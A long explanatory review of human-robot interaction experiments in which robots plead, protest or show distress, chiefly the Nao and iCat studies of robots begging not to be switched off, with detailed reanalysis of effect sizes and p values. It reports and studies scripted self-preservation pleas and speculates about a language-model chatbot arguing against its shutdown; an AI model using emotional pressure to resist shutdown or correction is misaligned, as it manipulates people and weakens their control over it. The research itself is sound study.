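# Experiments in which robots and virtual agents plead or show distress to change what people do

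## What these experiments test and how their results are measured

In a number of experiments, a robot or an animated character pleads with a person, cries out or looks sad, and researchers measure whether the person then acts differently. Most of this work comes from human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people deal with robots. In one experiment at the University of Duisburg-Essen, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), each student spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether pizza is better than pasta. A voice over the loudspeakers then told the student that they could switch the robot off. For half of the participants, the robot immediately responded with a scripted plea, "Please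 do not switch me off!", and a sentence about being scared. The researchers filmed what the students did.

The experiments test whether a machine's show of fear changes what people do to it when they have every reason to think of it as a machine.

A *distress display* is the words, sounds, facial expressions or movements by which a machine appears to suffer, fear or grieve. A *plea* is a distress display joined to a request, as in the Nao's line. *Emotional leverage* is the change in people's behaviour that a display of emotion produces beyond the effect of the same request without it. Horstmann and colleagues compared a pleading robot with a silent one, so any difference between their groups could reflect the display of fear, the request, or both. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs another group whose robot asks to stay on in a flat voice, with no sign of fear.

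Researchers have tried several kinds of display. Robots object to being shut down or protest when a person gives them an order. Robots and virtual people show pain when someone strikes them or appears to give them electric shocks. Machines look or sound sad while they bargain over money or ask for help. Companion chatbots, which people talk to for company, respond to a goodbye with reproach or neediness.

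### Why a scripted plea might work

These experiments most often draw on the *media equation*, a theory Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass set out in a 1996 book. They claimed that people unthinkingly treat computers, television and new media much as they treat other people. As Horstmann and colleagues recount the theory, a few cues are enough to trigger this social response, such as language, interactivity or a role that a human usually fills. These cues draw people's attention away from their knowledge that a computer has no feelings. Reeves and Nass argued that the brain never had to learn to tell real social cues from false ones, because for thousands of years only humans showed rich social behaviour. Experiments in this tradition found that people applied gender stereotypes to computers and gave them polite feedback to their "face". Shutdown is an awkward case for the theory because people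 switch off devices every day, and doing so has no equivalent at the end of a conversation with a person.

A second idea is *mind attribution*, how far a person takes a machine to have a mind. It has two dimensions: *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and choose, and *experience*, the capacity to feel, such as pain or fear. The Nao's line appeals to both, because "do not" expresses a will and "I am scared" expresses a feeling, and the students who spared the robot gave reasons of both kinds. Someone who credits a robot with agency alone may see a wish to respect or a fault to correct, while someone who credits it with experience may see a being that could be hurt. Chin, Haring and Kim (2023) review research on empathy for robots in *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*. They cite work in which a robot's human-like features and its perceived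 agency both affected people's empathy when the robot was punished. They also warn that the field has no established method and that results may not be directly comparable because the robots differ so much.

### How researchers run such a study

Most studies begin with a cover story, because people who know that a study is about their compassion may exaggerate or hide it. The students in Duisburg heard that the study would test a new algorithm for the robot's conversation. The experimenter showed them the on/off button while demonstrating several other functions, and never mentioned that they would later get to use it. The experimenter also needed a reason to leave the room, and claimed to be checking a data transfer to a computer one floor up.

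In fact the experimenter sat in another room and chose the robot's replies from a script. Researchers call this a *Wizard of Oz* setup, in which a hidden person controls a machine that seems to act on its own. It is very common. Of the studies that *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) covers, 24 used a hidden operator and 10 used an autonomous robot. The method lets researchers test behaviour that current robots cannot yet produce reliably, and it gives every participant nearly the same conversation. The operator has to stay hidden because participants who know about a person may judge the robot differently. Participants in *Anthropomorphism of Robots* rated a robot as more human when the researchers told them that a person was steering it, quite possibly because they were judging the person.

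The weak point in these experiments is the wizard, the hidden person who controls the robot. Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 experiments and found that about 91 percent restricted what the wizard could make the robot do, but only 11 percent restricted how the wizard interpreted participants' behavior. Fewer than 6 percent reported training the wizard, and fewer than 4 percent reported measuring the wizard's errors. The wizard also often knows what result the team hopes for. In *Too good to be true* (2024), an experiment on robots that offer gifts, the main researcher was the only wizard and knew the hypotheses. He tried to limit the resulting bias by using a detailed script and practicing in a pilot study. In a shutdown experiment, the plea is a fixed recording or line of text, so the wizard's hopes would affect the results mainly through the conversation before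 it.

Researchers randomly assign each participant to meet either the pleading robot or, in the *control condition*, a version without the display. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, patience, fondness for robots and every other trait, so a difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the display. The choice of control determines which effect the experiment measures. Greussing, Gaiser and colleagues (2022) do not name an ideal control in *Researching interactions between humans and machines*, because the best choice depends on the research question.

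The experiments end with an important step, the debriefing, in which the experimenter explains the deception. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people in Glasgow to strike Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, and stopped them as soon as they stood up to do it. Of the 65 people whose interviews they analysed, 13 felt tricked, and some called themselves gullible or stupid for going along. Deception can also leave people with a false idea of what robots can do. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) finds no standard practice for handling deception.

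### What the researchers measure

The simplest measure is *compliance*, whether the person does what the machine asks or refrains from what it objects to. Compliance is hard to fake because it is an act, but recording it as a yes or no leaves out the person's reasons. A participant may leave a robot on out of pity, curiosity about what it will do next, or fear of pressing the wrong thing. The experimenter's wording also matters. Horstmann and colleagues told the students, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot", and afterwards asked whether this had sounded like a request or a free choice. The average answer was almost exactly in the middle of the scale. In Glasgow, all but three participants agreed to hit Pepper, but in interviews 37 people said they had not wanted to and had thought the experiment required it. Twenty described giving the robot only a light tap.

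*Hesitation time*, the number of seconds between the instruction or plea and the person's first attempt to act, captures some of this reluctance. But people hesitate for many reasons. Pepper made no plea, and people still paused, 30 of them because they were taking in the strange instruction, 25 because they were thinking about the robot's price, and 18 because the mallet was heavier than they expected. Six wondered whether it was a joke. A control condition cancels out worries that both groups share, such as the price, but not the surprise caused by the plea itself. A person who waits eight seconds may feel sorry for the robot or may be working out why a machine has begun to talk about fear.

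Teams also measure hesitation time differently. Horstmann and colleagues timed from the end of the announcement, or of the robot's objection, to the student's first push on the button, even if that push failed. Riddoch and Cross stopped timing when the person began to stand, so the times from the two experiments are not comparable. People who never press the button have no hesitation time, and Horstmann and colleagues left them out of the timing analysis. This presumably removes the people whom the plea moved most, so the remaining times may understate its effect.

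*Self-report* covers questionnaires and interviews about sympathy, stress or intentions. It can capture feelings that don't show in behaviour, but people may say what seems decent or what they think the experimenter hopes to hear. Many scales come from research on relations between humans, and Greussing and colleagues doubt that these always transfer to machines. Some studies collect only self-reports and don't measure behaviour. In *Robots with tears can convey enhanced sadness and elicit support intentions*, participants looked at a picture of a robot, read for example that it would be dismantled the next day, and rated sentences such as "I would offer support to this robot" without having to do anything for it.

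### How large is an effect?

Four numbers recur in this literature, and an invented experiment can illustrate them. Twenty people hear a robot plead to be left on, and six of them leave it on. In the control condition, twenty others meet a silent robot, and two of them leave it on. The numbers who comply and do not comply are *a* and *b* after the plea (6 and 14), and *c* and *d* in the control condition (2 and 18). The 14 people who switch the robot off after the plea wait 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (SD, the typical spread around the average) of 8. The 18 who switch it off in the control condition wait 6 seconds on average, with an SD of 4.

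| Measure | Formula | Invented example | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | a/(a+b) − c/(c+d) | 30% − 10% = 20 points | −4 to 44 points |
| Odds ratio | (a/b) ÷ (c/d) | (6/14) ÷ (2/18) = 3.9 | 0.7 to 22 |
| Cohen's d | (M₁ − M₂) ÷ pooled SD | (9 − 6) ÷ 6.07 = 0.49 | −0.2 to 1.2 |
| Partial eta squared | SS(effect) ÷ [SS(effect) + SS(error)] | 70.9 ÷ 1,174.9 = 0.06 | 0 to 0.26 |

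The risk difference is the easiest measure to read. A difference of 20 points means that about twenty more people in every hundred spare the robot because of the plea. The odds ratio compares odds, the number of people who comply for each one who does not. For the same risk difference, it is much larger when almost nobody complies in the control condition. A rise from 40 to 60 percent is also a difference of 20 points, but its odds ratio is only 2.25. If the plea has no effect, the risk difference is 0 and the odds ratio is 1.

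Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, M₁ and M₂, divided by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of the spread among people. The pooled standard deviation is √{[(n₁−1)SD₁² + (n₂−1)SD₂²] ÷ (n₁+n₂−2)}, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and SD₁ and SD₂ are their standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, though Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary. He also notes that d is too high in small samples and recommends a corrected version, Hedges's g, which is 0.48 here.

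Partial eta squared is a share of variation, calculated as SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error)). SS stands for sum of squares, SS(effect) is the variation that the display accounts for, and SS(error) is the variation among people within the same condition. In an experiment with several factors, the formula leaves out the variation that the other factors explain. The usual benchmarks for small, medium and large effects are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14. The same difference in seconds can produce different values in different designs, so partial eta squared is a poor way to compare studies whose designs differ.

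The last column of the table deserves more attention than it usually gets. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the handbook that the medical-evidence network Cochrane publishes, insist that every estimate should come with a measure of its uncertainty. For the risk difference, with p₁ and p₂ as the two shares who comply, the interval is

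(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂],

which here gives 0.20 ± 0.24. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true difference (the formula is rough when counts are as low as two). The invented data therefore fit a plea that moves nearly half of all people, and they also fit a plea that moves nobody.

With groups this small, each person's choice has a large effect on the results. If two of the six people who spared the robot had pressed the button, the risk difference would have halved to 10 points and the odds ratio would have dropped to 2.25. With 200 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 12 and 28 points.

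Small samples also lead to exaggerated published effects when journals prefer results that differ clearly from zero. In the invented experiment, if two people in the control condition comply, seven of the twenty in the plea condition would have to comply for the interval to exclude zero, a difference of 25 points. If the true difference is 20 points, a study of this size can find a difference that large only when chance exaggerates the effect. Lakens warns that, because of this selection, even an analysis that pools many studies may overestimate the true effect.

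## Robots that ask not to be switched off

Eleven years before the Duisburg study, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people in Eindhoven switch off a robot that begged to stay on (*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, 2007). The robot was the iCat, a 38-centimetre machine from Philips with ears, movable eyebrows and a mouth. The paper's title comes from a song in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which the computer HAL 9000 sings ever more slowly while an astronaut pulls out its memory modules. The researchers built the same effect into the iCat's off switch, a dial. The further a participant turned it, the slower the iCat spoke, and turning it back sped the speech up again.

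### Begging while the dial turns

Each participant first spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden combination of colours, with the iCat as a partner. The researchers varied whether a solver program gave the robot good or poor suggestions to pass on, and whether the robot asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. The written instructions had told participants that they would have to switch the robot off at the end, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order to do so came over a walkie-talkie, the iCat began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The experimenter did not press anyone further, and participants could leave the robot on.

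All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, but some took longer than others. The researchers measured the time in seconds from the order until the dial reached "off".

| iCat's suggestions | Disagreeable iCat | Agreeable iCat |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11.8 s (SD 6.1, 11 people) | 17.7 s (SD 17.3, 11 people) |
| Good | 15.3 s (SD 8.9, 8 people) | 34.5 s (SD 23.1, 8 people) |

People took almost three times as long to switch off the clever, polite robot as the useless, pushy one. Turning the dial took only one or two seconds on average, so nearly all the delay came before the dial moved. The robot's agreeableness and intelligence each lengthened the delay by a statistically significant amount, though only just for intelligence (p = .048). The average of 34.5 seconds for the clever, polite robot comes from eight people whose times varied widely, and its 95% confidence interval runs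 from about 15 to 54 seconds. The researchers started with 49 participants and lost 11, seven of them because a software fault gave them the same puzzle several times. They asked readers to treat the results "with great care".

Bartneck and colleagues explained the delay with two ideas. One is reciprocity, the social rule that a favour deserves a favour. The media equation extends this rule to computers, so a robot that helped in the game has earned some consideration. The other is that the robot seemed alive, because switching it off can harm it only if it is alive to some degree. Years later, in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, Bartneck repeated that "people perceive robots to be somewhat alive". But the 2007 experiment used hesitation to measure how alive the robot seemed, and then used how alive it seemed to explain the hesitation. Testing the idea would have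 required an independent measure, such as a questionnaire about whether the robot seemed alive.

The data count against the simpler explanation that people delayed switching off the robot because they were enjoying themselves. Participants liked playing with the unintelligent robot more than with the intelligent one, but switched it off sooner.

The iCat begged in all four groups, so the experiment reveals little about the effect of the plea itself. The delay of 34.5 seconds shows how the robot's earlier behaviour affected people who heard it beg, but not how long they would have taken if it had stayed silent.

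### Adding a silent robot

Horstmann and colleagues had a Nao robot plead with 43 students not to be switched off and stay silent with 42 others. Technical faults spoiled the sessions of another four. The researchers also varied the ten-minute conversation before the shutdown. In the social version, Nao joked and talked about its own life. It said it was looking forward to its birthday, and when a student preferred pizza to pasta, it replied that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the functional version, it confirmed the student's choice, noted that this had worked well and moved on to the next question. Both versions were polite and used speech and gestures, but the functional Nao never claimed to have experiences or opinions.

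After the last question, the voice on the loudspeakers said that saving the data might take some time and that the students could switch the robot off if they liked. They had no particular reason to, and nobody had told them that the robot would lose its memory. The silent Nao then did nothing, while the other Nao made its plea, which ended, "I am scared that it will not brighten up again!"

Thirteen of the 43 students who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. The researchers counted anyone who tried to switch Nao off as having done so, because the button was awkward to use. Of the 71 students who tried, 35 needed more than one attempt, and the experimenter had to help 11.

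The risk difference is 13/43 − 1/42 (30.2% − 2.4%), or about 28 percentage points. The formula given earlier puts the 95% interval at 28 ± 14.5, or roughly 13 to 42 points. Chance can hardly explain this difference, but the size of the plea's effect is uncertain. It may have changed what as few as one student in eight did, or as many as two in five.

The odds ratio is (13/30) ÷ (1/41), or about 18. Its interval comes from a calculation on the logarithm of the odds ratio:

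ln(17.8) ± 1.96 × √(1/13 + 1/30 + 1/1 + 1/41) = 2.88 ± 2.09.

Converting the two ends back from logarithms gives an interval of roughly 2 to 140 for the odds ratio. It is this wide because only one student left the silent robot on, and the term for that student, 1/1, makes up 88 percent of the sum under the square root. That student had been through the functional conversation, according to The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018). The risk difference is a better summary of this experiment because it depends less on one student's choice. If one more student had left the silent robot on, the odds ratio would have fallen from 18 to about 9, but the risk difference only from 28 to 25 percentage points.

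Students in the control group had only been told that they could switch the robot off, and 41 of 42 did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people have learned to turn a device off once it has served its purpose. The plea overcame this habit in about three students out of ten. But they could leave the robot on without disobeying an order, giving up money or staying longer. A plea that asked for such a sacrifice might have a much smaller effect than the 28 percentage points found here.

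The kind of conversation made no clear difference to the decision (p = .24). Horstmann and colleagues had expected students to be more reluctant to switch off a robot that had joked and confided in them, especially once it pleaded. If anything, the result was the opposite, since eight of the 13 who gave in to the plea had had the functional conversation and five the social one, according to Electronics360's *Would You Switch Off a Robot That Begs For Its 'Life'?* (2018). Because so few people left the robot on, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

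Horstmann and colleagues argue that the result supports the media equation, because students considered the robot's wishes in a situation that never arises between people. But the theory also led them to predict that richer social behaviour would make people gentler, and ten minutes of it had no measurable effect of that kind, while a single frightened sentence had far more effect.

### How long people waited

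The students who tried to switch Nao off waited 10.0 seconds on average after the plea, compared with 4.7 seconds when it made no plea. The plea accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in waiting time (partial eta squared 0.13). These averages cover 69 students and exclude the 14 who never tried, one who misunderstood the announcement, and one who forgot how to switch the robot off.

Excluding students who refused to switch the robot off removed 13 of the 43 in the plea group but only one in the silent group, so the 10.0 seconds reflect only students willing to override a plea, while the 4.7 seconds reflect nearly the whole silent group.

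The averages also obscure a large difference between the two conversations. Horstmann and colleagues did not report how many people they timed in each of the four groups, so the table uses the only group sizes that reproduce their published averages.

| Conversation | Nao at the end | People timed | Average wait | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Pleaded | 16 | 6.2 s | 4.6 s |
| Social | Silent | 21 | 5.1 s | 2.2 s |
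| Functional | Pleaded | 14 | 14.4 s | 15.4 s |
| Functional | Silent | 18 | 4.3 s | 2.5 s |

After the social conversation, the plea added about one second to the time students took to switch Nao off, compared with about ten seconds after the functional conversation. The researchers had predicted the reverse. They now suggest that the plea surprised students who had only had the functional conversation. It was the robot's first sign of feeling or will and clashed with the impression they had formed, so they needed time to make sense of it. Students who had already heard about Nao's birthday and taste in food had got used to personal remarks and had probably found some explanation for them.

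The explanation is plausible. When Nao stayed silent, which of the two conversations the students had made no difference to how long they waited, which fits the idea that a clash between the conversation and the plea caused the delay. How much the students liked the robot did not explain their waiting either. But the researchers did not measure surprise or mental effort. They asked students why they had switched the robot off and what they had thought at that moment, but reported only the reasons of those who left it on. The unreported answers could test the explanation, because they came from the students whose hesitation it is meant to explain.

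The pattern has other possible explanations. Nao's social conversation was full of jokes, and students who had heard about the giant pizza may have taken the plea as another one. Students may also have been curious to see what else the robot would do after it suddenly cried out following ten dull minutes. Horstmann and colleagues mention curiosity when they discuss students who are keen on technology.

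A more basic problem is that waiting times in the slowest group varied so widely. Their standard deviation of 15.4 seconds is larger than their average of 14.4 seconds. Since nobody can wait less than zero seconds, a few of these 14 students must have waited much longer than the others. If one of them had waited a full minute, the other thirteen would have averaged just under 11 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues used a test that assumes about equal variance in every group, but the variance in this group is some fifty times as large as in the social group with the silent robot. They report p = .004 for the difference between the two groups that heard the plea. Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances, gives about .075 with the published figures, which would not usually count as significant. The same test still shows that the plea lengthened waiting overall (p of about .02). It is therefore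 fairly safe to conclude that the plea made people wait longer, but much less certain that it worked best after a cold conversation.

The result also conflicts with the one from Eindhoven, where people hesitated longest over the friendlier robot. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. The agreeable iCat cooperated politely on a shared problem, while the social Nao chatted about itself. Switching off the iCat supposedly destroyed its personality, whereas Nao could presumably be switched on again. Bartneck and colleagues also started timing at the order to switch the robot off, so their figures include any time people spent listening to it beg, while Horstmann and colleagues started after the plea. In both experiments the striking average comes from a small group whose hesitation times varied widely, so some of the conflict may be due to chance.

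### Whose waiting the plea lengthened

Before the experiment, the students had filled in the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which measures how far people agree with sentences such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot". Horstmann and colleagues tested whether these attitudes changed the effect of the robot's plea. Among students whose attitudes were one standard deviation friendlier than average, the plea lengthened the wait by about 9 seconds. Among students one standard deviation more hostile than average, it lengthened the wait by about 1 second, which is indistinguishable from zero.

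Enthusiasm for technology seemed to work in a similar way. The plea added about 9 seconds among the more enthusiastic students and about 2 among the less enthusiastic. The researchers counted this as a confirmed prediction, but the test of whether enthusiasm changed the plea's effect gave p = .077. They relied on the effect being significant in one group and not in the other, which can easily happen by chance even when two groups respond in the same way. The result for enthusiasm is therefore weaker than the one for attitudes.

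These analyses cover only the people who eventually tried to press the button, and the few who waited very long heavily influence the results. If two or three of those few happened to like robots, attitudes would appear to matter a lot. Horstmann and colleagues did not report testing whether attitudes predicted who left the robot on, although they had clearer evidence of an effect on that outcome.

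Students liked the Nao better after a social conversation, and those who liked it better reported slightly more stress after the shutdown. The conversation's indirect effect on stress was small, 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 4. This suggests that liking a robot can make switching it off less pleasant without making people any slower to do it.

### Why some people spared the robot

The 14 students who left Nao on wrote down their reasons, and some gave more than one. Eight felt sorry for the robot because it had said it was afraid. Six did not want to act against its will. Three wrote that they had been given a free choice. Two wanted to see whether it would keep talking with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the plea. One woman explained, "Because Nao said he does not want to be switched off". A 21-year-old man wrote that a good human does not want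 to make anything or anyone feel fear.

The answers suggest that the plea worked in at least two ways, through pity for a robot that seemed afraid and through respect for one that seemed to have a will. Only pity depends on the show of fear. If the six students who mentioned Nao's will would also have refused to switch off a robot that calmly asked to stay on, the effect of the show of fear is smaller than 28 points. But no student met such a robot, and people's explanations of their own choices may be wrong. Some of the reasons would also apply to a machine with no social qualities. A person unsure how to operate an expensive robot might leave it on if a message on a screen said not to turn it off.

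Horstmann and colleagues favour the robot's will as the main cause, arguing that people took the objection as a sign of autonomy, which made Nao seem alive. They used standard questionnaires to collect ratings of how alive and how human it seemed, but analysed only the likeability ratings, so the explanation remains untested. They published the full data set, so anyone could check whether students who heard the plea rated Nao as more alive.

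Most of the students were not greatly troubled. On a slider from 1 to 101, they rated the ease of the decision at 75 on average and their scruples about switching Nao off at 39. The scruples ratings had a standard deviation of 36, with answers ranging from no qualms to serious ones. Seven in ten of those who heard the plea switched Nao off.

### Switching off a robot that makes no plea

Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, studied how people interpret the shutdown of a robot with no voice or face. At Reichman University in Herzliya, 40 students sorted screws by length for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm leaned towards them and seemed to follow their work. A researcher then asked each student to press the power switch to "prevent overheating". For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, which is how robots normally shut down, and the arm collapsed. For the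 other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped. An animator helped design this movement to look like falling asleep.

The researchers then asked the students to describe their experience and counted the words they used for the shutdown. Of the 20 who saw the sudden stop, 17 described it in negative terms such as "lifeless" and "dying", which Oberlender and Erel characterise as related to human death. Of the 20 who saw the slow folding, only three used negative terms, and the others talked about sleep or a return to a resting position. The difference is 70 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 48 to 92.

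People can evidently see a shutdown as a death even when the robot doesn't plead or look human. A silent robot used as a control in a plea experiment shows no deliberate signs of distress, but people may still react when it goes limp. In the Duisburg experiment, that reaction would have come too late to affect the students' decision, unless they had imagined the robot going limp beforehand. If an experiment asked people to switch the same robot off repeatedly, the reaction could affect their later decisions, because they would already know what the shutdown looks like.

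Some of the 17 may have been using a figure of speech, since people also say that a phone or a car battery has died. But the interviews suggest that many of them meant more than that. Of the 14 students who talked about their response to the sudden stop, 11 described a negative one. One called it "tragic" and "kind of sad", and another thought the robot looked helpless. Three responded positively, including one who found it interesting and cool. These reactions were immediate, and the researchers did not check whether any lasted beyond the session.

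The arm had already greeted the students with a nod and scanned the screws as if curious, and the researchers had tested these gestures to make sure that people understood them. Finding out how much of the talk of death depended on the gestures would require a group that met a motionless arm. The experiment also did not measure hesitation or refusal, so it cannot show whether a person who expects to see a robot "die" is slower to press the switch.

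The students' ratings of the arm do not fit well with Bartneck's account, in which people hesitate because a robot seems alive. Students who saw the arm collapse and heard it talk about death rated it as less alive than those who saw it fold up (2.7 against 3.1 on a five-point scale), and also as less intelligent and less likeable. The most likely reason is that they filled in the questionnaire after the shutdown, when they had just seen either a controlled movement or a collapse. Horstmann and colleagues also collected their ratings after the shutdown decision, so those ratings too may partly reflect how the session ended.

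Of the 20 students who saw the sudden stop, 18 thought the arm should shut down differently, and several described a slow folding movement much like the one the other group saw. A manufacturer could give its robots such a movement so that people could switch them off without discomfort. It could presumably also make the sudden stop look worse to get people to leave the robots running, though nobody has shown that this would work.

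### Has anyone repeated the result?

Few researchers have built on the Duisburg experiment. Spatola (2019), in *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?*, also used Nao. A human asked participants to switch the robot off while it protested, and Spatola connected their decision to their beliefs about the mind. One such belief is dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. The alternative is a computational view, on which the mind consists of processes that a machine could in principle carry out. According to Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, dualists had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more likely to switch Nao off.

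This makes sense if dualists believe that a machine cannot have a mind and so cannot really be afraid. But the dualists among Spatola's participants also tended to have more negative attitudes to robots, and either the belief or the dislike could explain the choice to switch the robot off. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare dualists and non-dualists who like robots equally.

Őrsi and colleagues came closest to repeating the plea, and found that 33 percent of 106 participants left Nao on even though the experimenter had told them to switch it off. That is close to the 30 percent in Duisburg, but every robot in their experiment pleaded, so they could not calculate what the plea added. Őrsi reported in his doctoral thesis, *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (2024), that he had found only one earlier study giving the share of people who obeyed such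 a plea, the one by Horstmann and colleagues. But Bartneck and colleagues had already reported a share of zero among 38 people, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent, still far below a third. The robots, the warnings and the wording of the instructions all differed, so it is unclear which accounts for the gap.

No one appears to have published a replication of the Duisburg experiment in 2025 or 2026 that included both a pleading and a silent robot. There also seems to be no published version in which a language-model chatbot asks a person not to shut it down. The 28-point estimate therefore rests on one experiment with 85 participants, nearly all students at one German university.

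Nao had one fixed plea, so it could not have given a suitable reply to a student who asked why it was afraid or promised to switch it back on in an hour. A chatbot built on a language model could answer each objection and change its appeal when the first one failed. That might persuade more people to leave it on, or it might give them more reasons to conclude that they were dealing with a program. An experiment could test this by comparing a chatbot that pleads once, one that keeps arguing, and one that says nothing.

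## Robots that protest against an order

Briggs and Scheutz, in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (2012), tested whether a robot could talk people out of an order by protesting about something it had made, rather than by pleading for itself as the robots in the shutdown experiments did. They had students at Tufts University in Massachusetts tell a Nao robot to knock down a tower of drink cans that it had apparently just built. They published the results again, with a third experiment, in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014).

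They wanted to find a way for robots to dissuade people from unethical commands. They argued that a robot that merely refuses obstructs the person without changing what the person wants, so the person may reach the same goal by other means, or use an override if the robot has one. A protest adds social pressure to drop the idea. The tower of cans stood in for something a person ought not to destroy.

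### The protest, step by step

The room held three towers of cans wrapped in coloured paper, one red, one yellow and one blue. An instruction sheet told participants that they had to get the robot to knock down at least one tower, and that knocking down more cans would test the robot more fully. It listed four spoken commands: find a tower, knock it down, stop, and "We're done."

The experimenter then left the room on the pretext of checking a microphone. While the student waited, the Nao placed the last can on the red tower, raised its arms and said, "Yay! I did it!" It introduced itself as Noah and said that it had taken a long time to build the tower and was very proud of it. When the experimenter came back and carried the robot to the middle of the room, it waved goodbye and asked the student to be careful around its tower. The experimenter left again and controlled the robot from outside.

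In the control condition, the Nao obeyed every order and walked straight through the red tower like any other. In the protest condition, it knocked down the yellow and blue towers just as readily, but its response to an order to topple the red one depended on how many times the student had already given it:

1. After the first order, it said, "Look, I just built the red tower!"
2. After the second, it said, "But I worked really hard on it!"
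3. After the third, it said, "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made sobbing noises.
4. After the fourth, it walked slowly to the tower with its head down. It knelt and sobbed again just before or just after knocking the tower down.

A student could call the robot off at any point and send it to another tower. If the protest had already passed the second step, it went back to that step, so a student who sent the robot back to the red tower got at least one more refusal.

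The Nao first gives a reminder, then says how hard it has worked, and shows no distress until its third response. A student who gave up after the second response never saw it kneel or heard it sob. Briggs and Scheutz recorded which step each person reached but did not publish how many stopped at each one, so it is unclear how many of those who gave in had seen any distress.

### How many people gave in

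The first experiment compared protest with no protest. The researchers ran the second to look for reasons people reacted differently to the protest, and the third to test whether it mattered whose tower the robot was defending.

| Experiment | Robot taking the orders | People | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builder, no protest | 10 | 0 (0%) |
| 1 | Builder, protested | 10 | 4 (40%) |
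| 2 | Builder, protested | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| 3 | Onlooker, protested | 14 | 7 (50%) |

All ten students in the control condition toppled the red tower, although they too had seen the robot express pride and heard it ask them to be careful. Six of the ten in the protest group toppled it, but most of those six did not do so straight away. After the robot objected, eight of the ten sent it to a different tower, and some of them later came back to the red one. The other two had saved the red tower for last, so they had no other tower to switch to. Briggs and Scheutz described the protest group as more hesitant but did not time anyone, so there are no hesitation times to compare with those from Eindhoven and Duisburg.

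One of the eight people who spared the tower in the second experiment never tried to have it knocked down, so never heard the protest. Without that person, seven out of 12 people spared it.

The 2014 paper gives two different counts of the people who knocked over the red tower in this experiment. According to its results section, eight of the 13 did not, which leaves five who did. According to its discussion section, six did. The correct count is five, because the people who knocked it over gave average ratings of 7.6 and 5.4 on two questions with a scale from 1 to 9. Five whole-number ratings can produce both averages, while six can produce neither. The six may be a slip carried over from the first experiment, in which six people did knock over the tower.

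### Recalculating the test

Briggs and Scheutz reported a significant difference in the first experiment (p = .0433). The 2012 paper prints .4334, evidently with a zero missing. They used Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups because it counts every way the results could have turned out.

Suppose the protest made no difference, and four of the 20 students would have spared the tower whichever robot they met. Random assignment could scatter those four among the 20 places in 4,845 ways. In 210 of these, all four land in the protest group, as they did in the experiment. The probability is

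210 ÷ 4,845 = .043.

This is a one-sided p value, because it counts only the extreme result in the direction the researchers expected. A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme result in the opposite direction, with all four in the control group. That adds another 210 ways:

(210 + 210) ÷ 4,845 = .087.

By the usual threshold of .05, the first result is significant and the second is not.

Briggs and Scheutz disclosed in the 2012 paper that they used a one-sided test, explaining that, if anything, they expected the protest to make people more reluctant. A one-sided test is defensible when the opposite effect is impossible or of no interest. Here the opposite effect was possible, because a robot that argues back might irritate people or make them determined to have their way, and a designer who hoped to prevent unethical orders would need to know that.

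The confidence interval has the same problem. The papers give it as 0 to 0.93 without saying what it measures, but the figures match a one-sided interval for the odds ratio of toppling the tower. Its upper limit is just below 1, the value for no effect. The two-sided interval runs from 0 to about 1.3, so it includes 1.

The evidence from the first experiment is therefore weak. If one more student had toppled the tower after the protest, even the one-sided p value would have risen to .105. Four refusals among ten people are consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, and the control group's zero is consistent with a rate of up to 31 percent.

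The later experiments make a real effect much more likely. Across all three experiments, 19 of the 37 people in the protest conditions, about half, left the tower standing. Comparing all of them with the ten control participants gives a two-sided p value of about .003. But experiments 2 and 3 had no control groups of their own, so this comparison relies on the control group from the first experiment. The researchers did not randomly assign people to that group or the later experiments, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how the students had heard about the study. Combining the experiments also does not enlarge the control group, which still has only ten people.

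In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, a later review of these experiments, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) estimate that roughly one-third to one-half of people stopped before the protests ran out. The estimate includes follow-ups with a robot that did not look human and with written instead of spoken protests.

### Pity, persuasion or a robot that won't work

The control condition differed from the protest condition in more than the show of distress. The robot knocked down the tower after one order in the control condition but only after four in the protest condition, where it also gave reasons, said please and sobbed. If a faulty Nao had silently ignored the first three orders, some students would probably have moved on to another tower or declared themselves done, even without an emotional appeal.

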